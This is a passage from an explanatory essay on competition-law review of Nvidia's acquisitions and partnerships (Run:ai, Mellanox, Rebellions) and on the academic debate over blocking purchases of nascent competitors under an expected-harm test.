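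Run:ai also worked only with Nvidia's GPUs before the deal, according to *Summary of Key Developments*, a bulletin from Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that acted on the deal. Nvidia therefore had no existing support for AMD's chips to remove, which makes immediate harm to AMD unlikely. But an independent Run:ai might have added support for other chips later to win more customers, and software that ran jobs equally well on any chip would have made it easier to leave Nvidia. The Commission's finding about Run:ai's present position has little bearing on that possibility. Its finding about alternatives is more relevant, because other companies could write such software if Run:ai didn't.

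Nvidia may also have had a motive to suppress Run:ai's product, which could in theory have reduced Nvidia's sales. If a customer's 1,000 GPUs were busy 40% of the time and better scheduling raised that to 80%, 500 GPUs could do the same work. This motive was probably weak in 2024, because Nvidia could sell almost every AI chip it could get made, and customers who got more work from each GPU had a reason to prefer Nvidia's.

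Nvidia's later behaviour supports the clearance. The companies completed the deal on 30 December 2024, as Republic World's *Nvidia Closes $700 Million Run:ai Acquisition After Regulatory Hurdles* (2024) reported, and Run:ai said it would make its software open source. In April 2025 Nvidia released the scheduler, a central part of the product, under an open licence that lets anyone, including AMD, adapt it, though Nvidia still decides how much work to put into its own version.

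In January 2025, after winning clearance, Nvidia asked the General Court to annul the Commission's decision to accept the referral. It argued that a referral based on a call-in power conflicts with the Illumina judgment, because companies still can't tell in advance whether the Commission will review their deal. The argument has some force, because although Italy's law says when its authority may act, "a concrete risk to competition" is much less predictable than a sales figure. If the EU courts accepted Nvidia's argument, the Commission would lose its main way of reviewing start-up purchases before they become hard to undo. National authorities could still call in such deals, but each would have to carry out its own review.

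### The Commission's new guidelines

On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which replace those of 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. The guidelines treat some increases in scale as good for competition, and for the first time they explain how the Commission will assess potential killer acquisitions, as EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) describes. The press disagreed about the guidelines' direction, and the headlines of Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) are both partly right.

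The guidelines don't change the thresholds, so they can't help with a deal that never reaches the Commission. The legal test is still whether a merger would "significantly impede effective competition".

The 2004 guidelines already covered potential competition. Under them, the Commission considered whether a potential competitor already restrained the market or had a "significant likelihood" of growing into an effective competitor, and whether enough other potential competitors would remain. American courts ask similar questions, but the European procedure favours the regulator more. The Commission can prohibit a merger itself, and the companies then have to appeal, whereas the FTC must first persuade a judge.

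The Commission published a draft of the new guidelines for comment on 30 April 2026. The draft listed loss of potential competition, loss of innovation and entrenchment of a dominant position as separate kinds of harm. For innovation, it distinguished between companies whose research projects overlap and companies whose general ability to innovate overlaps. According to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026), a company with no sales could still count as an important competitor because of its research, patents or access to technology. In some cases, a high valuation relative to sales would also be evidence that a company is an important competitor.

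The last of these indicators would apply to most successful start-ups, including Run:ai, but as with Groq, a high price doesn't show the buyer's motive.

The draft's entrenchment theory would fit Nvidia's software purchases better. *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (Baeten, Batchelor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission would look for a company buying assets that others need to compete in a core market it dominates. The Commission could apply this theory to a purchase of orchestration software or a model-sharing site even if the seller would never have made a chip.

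To reassure investors, the draft guidelines also include an "innovation shield" for mergers that the Commission expects to be harmless. The Commission would in principle allow a deal if the companies' products and research did not overlap and were not closely related. If they did overlap, the shield could still apply when the companies' combined share was below 40% and at least three independent firms had comparable research projects.

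Nvidia could not have used the draft shield to buy a start-up with a competing AI chip, because the shield excluded the largest firm in the market. AMD might have been able to use it, but only if three other companies had comparable projects. That requirement would be easy to meet if Google's and Amazon's chips counted, and difficult otherwise. Houthoff expects it to limit the shield's use in semiconductors, where few companies do comparable research.

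The draft also said that a stake without control could contribute to a finding of harm, but it disregarded stakes below 5%. Nvidia owned at most about 4.4% of Intel. EU merger law covers only deals that change who controls a company, so the Commission could not review that purchase as a standalone deal. The draft's rule would matter if Nvidia bought another processor designer while it owned at least 5% of Intel.

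The April draft of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026) states that the Commission cannot depart from the guidelines without justification, whereas the American guidelines don't bind anyone. A start-up's buyer could therefore rely on the shield in court. The guidelines are unlikely to lead to many more prohibitions, though. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years, and 95% without conditions.

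### China's conditions on Nvidia and Mellanox

China has had a stronger hold over Nvidia through an older deal. In 2019 Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox, an Israeli-American maker of data-centre networking equipment, for $6.8 billion. Mellanox was an established company, so authorities had no trouble with thresholds. The European Commission cleared the purchase in December 2019 after a first-stage review and without conditions, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *NVIDIA Receives Unconditional Phase 1 Clearance for Mellanox Acquisition* (2019). (Cleary Gottlieb represented Nvidia.)

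China's State Administration for Market Regulation approved the deal in April 2020 on several conditions. In China, Nvidia had to:

- keep supplying its GPUs and Mellanox's equipment on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms
- sell the two separately, without forcing customers to take both or treating them worse if they bought only one
- keep each product compatible with other companies' equipment, and give those companies the technical information they needed
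- protect confidential information that other manufacturers shared

After six years, which ended in April 2026, Nvidia could ask the regulator to lift the conditions. They did not expire automatically.

These conditions look well aimed as competition policy. Mellanox became the core of the networking business that now helps tie customers to Nvidia, and US officials are asking whether Nvidia has used its GPUs to sell networking equipment. The Chinese conditions banned that practice years earlier. They also resemble the commitments that Nvidia later offered American regulators when it tried to buy Arm.

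The enforcement is much harder to interpret. On 9 December 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken the conditions, a week after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. On 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both the conditions and China's antimonopoly law, and said it would investigate further. It didn't say what Nvidia had done. American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid that day.

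The regulator hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell which breach it found. US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best AI chips in China without a licence, and the regulator may have counted this as a failure to supply GPUs on fair terms. In that case, Nvidia can't obey both governments. The regulator may instead have found that Nvidia forced Chinese customers to buy networking equipment, and that finding would be useful evidence for regulators elsewhere.

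Weeks later the case became part of a trade agreement. In November 2025, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, the White House said China would end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including antitrust investigations. Because a government can trade a case like this for concessions, neither bringing it nor dropping it is good evidence of whether the company broke the law.

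Earlier deals also suggest that trade disputes affect China's merger reviews. Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2018 after failing to get Chinese approval. That December, after another meeting between the two presidents, the White House said Xi was open to approving the deal if the companies proposed it again. Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of Tower, an Israeli foundry, in 2023 because Chinese approval did not come in time. The regulator did not need to prove anything to stop either deal, because merger agreements expire if approval takes too long.

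Some Chinese decisions should still be taken seriously, because China buys a large share of the world's chips and its regulator has a genuine interest in who controls them. A decision deserves more weight if it identifies a specific practice, if regulators without a stake in the trade dispute share the concern, and if its timing doesn't match a negotiation. The 2020 conditions do fairly well on the first two criteria, while the 2025 finding does poorly on the first and third.

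### Who could review a purchase of Rebellions?

Rebellions, a Korean start-up founded in 2020 that designs inference chips, is the kind of company these rules are meant to cover. It has raised about $850 million and was recently valued at about $2.3 billion, and its investors include Arm, SK Hynix and Samsung's venture arm, according to CFi.CN. One of its founders has said that the rebellion in its name is ultimately against Nvidia.

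In August 2026 the chief executives of Nvidia and Rebellions met in California, and reports described early talks about technical cooperation, an investment or a purchase. *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions* (Dina, 2026) raised the possibility of a licence-and-hire deal like Nvidia's with Groq.

If Nvidia had bought the whole company, South Korea would have had the strongest claim to review the deal. Under its ordinary thresholds, the smaller company needs only 30 billion won (roughly $20 million) in assets or sales. A start-up that has raised $850 million would almost certainly meet that threshold, even with hardly any customers. Counting assets is a simple way to cover well-funded start-ups, though it would miss one that had already spent its money.

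The sale might also have needed the Korean government's approval on grounds other than competition. 권 (2026), in *[사이드B] '엔비디아 대항마' 리벨리온, 젠슨 황 손잡나…GPU+NPU 협력 주목*, explains that a foreign takeover of Rebellions could need the industry ministry's permission if the company's technology counts as nationally protected. A state-backed fund had agreed in March to invest 250 billion won in the company, which the government hopes will become a Korean rival to Nvidia. Officials might therefore have opposed a sale that would not have harmed customers, or accepted a harmful one in return for promises to invest in Korea.

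Other authorities would have had a weaker claim:

- *United States.* The companies might not have had to file, because Rebellions is foreign and may have few US sales or assets. Section 7 would still have applied.
- *European Union.* Rebellions' EU sales are very unlikely to reach €100 million, so the Commission would have needed a referral from a country with jurisdiction.
- *Germany and Austria.* A price near the company's valuation would have been far above both thresholds, but Rebellions would also have needed significant local activity.
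- *United Kingdom.* The newer test could have applied if Rebellions had a UK business or customer.
- *China.* The regulator can demand a filing for a deal below its thresholds if it suspects harm to competition, and Nvidia's other business there would have made it costly to ignore.

A licence-and-hire deal would have been harder for regulators to review. British officials have accepted that hiring a team can count as a merger, but a licence and job offers would not necessarily have met the tests in other countries, which are based on the purchase of shares, assets or control.

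The talks led only to a memorandum of understanding, which Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, signed on 9 November 2026. They plan to combine Nvidia's GPUs with Rebellions' chips in SK Telecom's data centres. The chips will connect through Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026). Nvidia (2026) presents the project as support for Korea's own AI infrastructure. The companies did not announce an investment or a purchase, so merger authorities have no transaction to review.

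For competition, this is probably better than a sale. Rebellions keeps its engineers and its independence, and gains a chance to prove its chips in a large data centre. But it could come to depend on Nvidia's interconnect, and could end up designing chips that complement GPUs rather than replace them. An industry source told 권 that companies combining their chips have to decide how much to reveal to each other, as Nvidia and Intel must. In July the Korean government agreed with AMD to test AMD's CPUs and GPUs alongside Korean inference chips, so Rebellions may be able to sell its chips for use with AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's.

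## Should it be easier to block such deals?

Rebellions stayed independent, but if Nvidia had bought it, an American judge would have asked whether it would probably have become a significant competitor. For most young chip companies, the answer is no. In *Nascent Competitors* (2020), Hemphill and Wu argue that the law should instead prohibit a purchase that is "reasonably capable of contributing significantly" to keeping the incumbent's market power. The D.C. Circuit used much the same test for Microsoft's sabotage of Netscape.

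Hemphill and Wu don't think the case law forces courts to find that a start-up would probably have succeeded before blocking its purchase. They also argue that this requirement would give a dominant firm a reason to buy start-ups before they look likely to succeed, while it can still do so freely.

### A small chance of a large loss

According to *Uncertain Harms* (Hemphill, 2020), the expected harm from removing a start-up is the benefit customers would have gained from its success, multiplied by the probability of that success. Courts that require proof that the start-up would probably have entered the market in effect treat every smaller probability as zero.

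Suppose a chip start-up has a 10% chance of creating $20 billion of benefits for buyers. A merger that removed it would cost them an expected $2 billion (0.1 × $20 billion). Suppose the merger would also be certain to bring them $0.5 billion, because the incumbent could build the start-up's technology into its own chips. Buyers would then lose $1.5 billion on average. A judge who compared expected harm with benefits would block the deal, but one who required the start-up's entry to be probable would allow it.

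If the true chance is 2%, the expected loss is $0.4 billion, less than the deal's $0.5 billion benefit, so the deal should go ahead. The break-even chance is 2.5% (0.5 ÷ 20), and nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance.

These amounts are realistic for AI chips. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $193.7 billion in its last financial year, so a rival that led Nvidia to cut its prices by 10% for one year would save buyers about $19 billion. But if a start-up's technology let Nvidia give customers even 1% more for their money, they would gain nearly $2 billion a year, enough to cancel the expected loss in the example.

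Dominant firms have reason to buy even start-ups that are unlikely to become rivals. Gilbert and Melamed (2024), in *Potential Competition and the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, show that whether such a purchase is profitable doesn't depend on the probability of entry, because a lower probability reduces both the start-up's price and the threat to the incumbent. In the earlier example, before any development costs, a start-up with a 20% chance of entering was worth 7 to its founders and up to 13 to the incumbent. At 2%, those figures would be 0.7 and 1.3, so the purchase would still be profitable. They conclude that courts have been too sceptical of these cases.

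Hemphill draws support from antitrust cases in which makers of brand-name drugs paid generic companies to drop patent challenges and stay out of the market. If a challenge had a 20% chance of saving customers $1 billion, paying to end it costs them an expected $200 million. He notes that the Supreme Court refused to ignore such harms just because they were improbable. The comparison is imperfect because a merger may benefit customers, while a payment to stay out of a market rarely does.

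### What the buyer thought

Outsiders struggle to estimate a start-up's chances, so Hemphill and Wu would look closely at what the buyer believed. NYU Law's *Eating to Win* gives the example of Visa, which agreed to pay $5.3 billion for Plaid, a financial technology company that was developing a rival way to pay online. A Visa executive wrote, "I don't want to be IBM to their Microsoft," and drew Plaid as a volcanic island still mostly under water. The Justice Department sued in November 2020, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later.

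Without such documents, Hemphill and Wu would consider whether the buyer paid more than the start-up would be worth if the deal did not reduce competition, and whether it had bought other young rivals. Both signs are ambiguous, as the Groq deal showed. Companies with careful lawyers produce less written evidence, so a rule that relied mainly on intent would catch careless buyers more often than dangerous ones.

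### Can anyone forecast well enough?

Douglas Ginsburg, a D.C. Circuit judge who took part in the Microsoft decision, and his law clerk replied to Hemphill in *A Certain Harm Overlooked* (Ginsburg and Philipoom, 2021). They agree that antitrust law should prevent substantial risks, but argue that no agency, court or merging company could arrive at a figure like 20% with any confidence.

Uncertainty about the probability alone is not a decisive objection. If a judge finds 10% and 2% equally plausible, the average is 6% and the expected loss is $1.2 billion, still well above the merger's benefit. Biased estimates are a bigger problem, because an agency that wants to win its case has reason to believe founders' most optimistic claims.

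Both sides accept that a good rule minimises the total cost of blocking good deals and allowing bad ones. Suppose a dominant firm proposes to acquire 100 start-ups, five with a 10% chance of success and 95 with a 2% chance. Using the earlier figures, each of the five deals costs buyers $1.5 billion on average, and each of the 95 gains them $0.1 billion.

| Rule | Harm avoided | Benefits lost | Result compared with allowing everything |
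|---|---|---|---|
| Block all 100 | $7.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $2.0 billion worse |
| Block after a review that catches four of the five harmful deals but also stops 19 of the 95 good ones | $6.0 billion | $1.9 billion | $4.1 billion better |

Even a fairly unreliable review can therefore do better than either a ban or no enforcement. A complete ban would be worthwhile only if more than one deal in 16 were harmful. Nobody knows what proportion of chip deals are harmful, and we can't infer it from the drug study by Cunningham and colleagues.

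Manne and colleagues oppose stricter rules and believe that most mergers benefit customers. Cooper, Wright and Yun (2020), in *Investigation into the State of Competition in the Digital Marketplace*, told Congress that existing law was adequate and that courts should presume harm only from conduct that is likely to harm consumers. The example suggests a weakness in that principle. If eight of the 100 deals were harmful, a ban would help buyers even though the other 92 were good, because each harmful deal would cost buyers far more than each good one would save them.

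Taladay and Oliver (2021), in *Analyzing Nascent Competitor Acquisitions Rationally*, object that agencies would be treating their ignorance as proof of harm. Both are competition lawyers, and Taladay's clients include two platform companies. They would rely on familiar evidence such as product roadmaps, the stage of development and the regulatory approvals still needed. Hemphill and Wu could accept all this evidence, since they disagree with Taladay and Oliver mainly about how high a probability it has to establish.

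Ezrielev (2022), in *Uncertainty and Two Theories of Harm in Nascent Competitor Acquisitions*, argues that when competition is far off and the market is hard to predict, an agency should examine the loss of innovation instead of the loss of future competition. This avoids distant forecasts, because an investigator can see today whether two chip companies have teams working on similar designs. The judge in the Edwards case relied on that kind of evidence.

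### Profitable exits and useful combinations

Stricter rules could mean fewer start-ups get funding, because many investors count on the start-up being sold. Hemphill replies that his approach would exclude only one or two buyers, and that a promising start-up should have "plenty of suitors".

This reply is incomplete, because other buyers may not pay as much. The start-up in the earlier example still had to spend 4 on development, so it was worth only 3 to anyone but the incumbent. Founders who first had to spend 5 would therefore start it only if they could hope to sell to the incumbent. Hemphill and Wu accept that investment in some start-ups would fall. They call this "a feature of antitrust enforcement rather than a bug" when an incumbent would just have bought those start-ups.

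Ginsburg and Philipoom, who quote that remark, answer that venture capital funds innovation even when investors hope to sell to an incumbent. That seems right for chips, where a start-up may build a working product before it finds a buyer. Selling to a different buyer can also disappoint investors. SoftBank bought the British AI chip designer Graphcore in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put into it.

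Hemphill and Wu would leave alone purchases of companies whose products merely complement the incumbent's. Ginsburg and Philipoom point out that this exception may protect fewer deals than it seems to, because future rivals often begin by making complements, as Netscape did with its browser.

Stricter rules could also block useful deals. Ginsburg and Philipoom compare Groupon, which turned down nearly $6 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth about $1 billion a decade later, with the navigation app Waze, which nearly tripled its users after Google bought it in 2013. These examples are weak evidence. Groupon may have had a poor business that would have lost value under Google too, and Waze's growth doesn't show what it would have done as a competitor to Google Maps.

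Taladay and Oliver give a better example. In 2001 the drug company Genzyme bought Novazyme while both were developing treatments for the same rare and often fatal disease. The FTC investigated and took no action. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, found no evidence that the merger had slowed either research programme, and thought it had probably helped patients.

Hemphill agrees that a deal should go ahead if its benefits are large enough, but he wants the companies to prove that the most threatened firm is also the best owner. If a less dominant buyer could deliver $0.4 billion of the $0.5 billion benefit, the incumbent's purchase would add only $0.1 billion. The break-even probability would then fall from 2.5% to 0.5%, and a judge should block the deal even if the start-up had only a 2% chance. This argument requires a real alternative buyer, and an actual offer, or at least serious talks, would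 be much better evidence of one than an economist's list of companies that might be interested.

Ginsburg and Philipoom's proposal is surprisingly close to Hemphill's. They would let an agency make its initial case by showing that an independent start-up was "reasonably likely" to bring significant innovation, either directly or by spurring others. The agency would not have to prove that the start-up would probably have become a significant competitor. The buyer could then show that the start-up would probably innovate more under its ownership.

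### Ways to change the rules

*Reversing the burden of proof.* The companies would have to prove that their deal is harmless. In the worked example, this would largely decide the case, because the government could never prove that a 10% chance is above 50%, and the companies could hardly prove that it is below 2.5%. Ezrielev asks how the companies could ever disprove a harm that is doubtful by the rule's own terms, and whether they could rely on equally speculative benefits. Under an expected-harm test they could, with each benefit multiplied by its probability.

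In January 2025 Senator Amy Klobuchar and 13 other Democrats introduced the *Competition and Antitrust Law Enforcement Reform Act of 2025*, which would reverse the burden of proof for many deals. In government cases, a company worth over $100 billion would have to justify any stake of more than $50 million that isn't exempt from HSR notification. The bill would also ban acquisitions that create "an appreciable risk of materially lessening competition", where "materially" means by more than a trivial amount. This test doesn't mention benefits to customers, so it could be stricter than an expected-harm test. For example, a 2% chance of losing $20 billion might count as an appreciable risk.

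A narrower presumption against dominant buyers would reverse the burden of proof only when the buyer is already dominant and the target might compete with it. Klobuchar's bill includes one for buyers that hold more than half of a market and gain control of a company with a "reasonable probability" of competing in it. Ezrielev describes broader proposals, including one in a 2020 House report that would also cover start-ups in "adjacent or related markets". He objects that nobody has defined an adjacent market. For Nvidia, the term could cover networking, scheduling software, model hosting or almost anything else in a data centre.

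One option is to require companies to report more deals. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in 2020 that the agency "ends up missing a large number of anticompetitive mergers every year" because companies don't have to report them. Wider notification would not change what the government has to prove, so it would not save the start-up in the example, but it would give officials a chance to act before engineers change employers. A rule aimed at large licences that come with job offers would have covered the Groq deal without burdening every small sale.

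Hemphill and Wu favour more challenges to completed deals, because more evidence emerges over time from documents and the buyer's behaviour. But that evidence never shows whether an acquired start-up would have succeeded alone. Manne and colleagues add that, even in hindsight, it is hard to separate a buyer's efficiency from its market power. Delay is a further problem in chip deals, because a court can't make engineers return to the start-up.

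In April 2026 Senator Cory Booker and four colleagues proposed the *Correcting Lapsed Enforcement in Antitrust Norms for Mergers Act* (2026), a drastic form of review after deals close. It covers deals that close between 20 January 2025 and 19 January 2029. Companies would have to undo deals worth at least $10 billion unless they convinced a court that the deal met certain conditions, such as no market share above 30%. For smaller deals, federal agencies or a state attorney general could order a sale if, for example, the president had publicly favoured an outcome. The bill responds more to political interference than to lost competition, so it could undo a harmless merger because of a remark by the president.

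| Change | Nvidia's stake in Intel | Nvidia's deal with Groq | Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed burden for very large companies | Nvidia would have to justify it | Only if the licence counts as an asset | Nvidia would have to justify it |
| Presumption against dominant buyers of possible rivals | Doesn't apply, because Nvidia gained no control | Only if the licence counts as an asset | Probably doesn't apply, unless it covers adjacent markets |
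| Notification of licence-and-hire deals | No effect | Notice before closing | No effect |
| Booker's bill | Open to review | Only if the HSR Act covers the deal | Kept separate, or undone if it closes before the bill becomes law |

Klobuchar's bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day she introduced it, and the U.S. Senate (2025) listed no further action as of July that year. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *After Live Nation Reveals Trump Role in DOJ Settlement* (2026) announced a third bill in October, from Representative Jamie Raskin. It would have judges examine federal antitrust settlements more closely, including any between the Justice Department and Nvidia over Hugging Face, but it would not make deals easier to block.

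A change could come sooner from California, where Nvidia, Intel and Groq are based. The state's Law Revision Commission, which recommends legislation, has voted for separate California merger provisions. According to its *Draft Language for Merger Provisions* (2025), the commission had not decided whether to adopt an "appreciable risk" standard. Its staff included that standard in one of the draft options in 2026.

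Courts might not need a new law. Section 7 also bans acquisitions that may "tend to create a monopoly". *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law*, a law review article, argues that this clause covers any merger with a reasonable probability of moving a company appreciably closer to monopoly power. Judges have mostly ignored the clause for decades, so relying on it would be risky for the government.

### What is different about chips

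High fixed costs and software lock-in make each chip start-up less likely to succeed, but they also let an incumbent keep its prices high for longer. Success is therefore rare but very valuable, and a probable-entry rule and an expected-harm test differ most in such cases. Gilbert and Melamed caution that some barriers are high enough to keep newcomers out whatever the incumbent does, and suggest this may be why there has been no significant new competition in mobile operating systems for about two decades. If CUDA is such a barrier, buying a start-up removes very little competition.

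The expected loss from a deal also shrinks as the number of other candidates grows. Suppose that several start-ups each have an independent 10% chance of success, and that a second success would add nothing for buyers. Buying one of three lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 27% to 19%, an expected loss of $1.6 billion. With 14 start-ups the loss is still just above the merger's $0.5 billion benefit, and with 15 it falls below. The case for stricter rules is stronger because probably only a handful of start-ups could get enough manufacturing capacity and memory to challenge Nvidia.

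Lock-in partly weakens the case for making these deals easier to block, because the start-ups' chances of success are not really independent. If AI developers found an easy way to leave CUDA, several start-ups might succeed together; otherwise, most would fail. Gilbert and Melamed explain that buying one company does less harm when chances are linked in this way, since another would probably enter whenever the acquired one would have.

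Both sides of the debate also appeal to governments' desire for strong national chipmakers. Klobuchar's bill includes a finding that dominant firms can harm American competitiveness by buying young rivals. Noah Phillips, then an FTC commissioner, warned in a 2021 speech quoted by Manne and colleagues that some proposed merger reforms would end up "sapping American competitiveness".

An expected-harm test would give officials more discretion in cases where they may have interests of their own, as the US government does through its stake in Intel. An official who wanted to protect a national champion could put a start-up's chance of becoming a rival at 2%, and one who wanted to punish the buyer could put it at 10%. A court would have trouble showing that either estimate was wrong.
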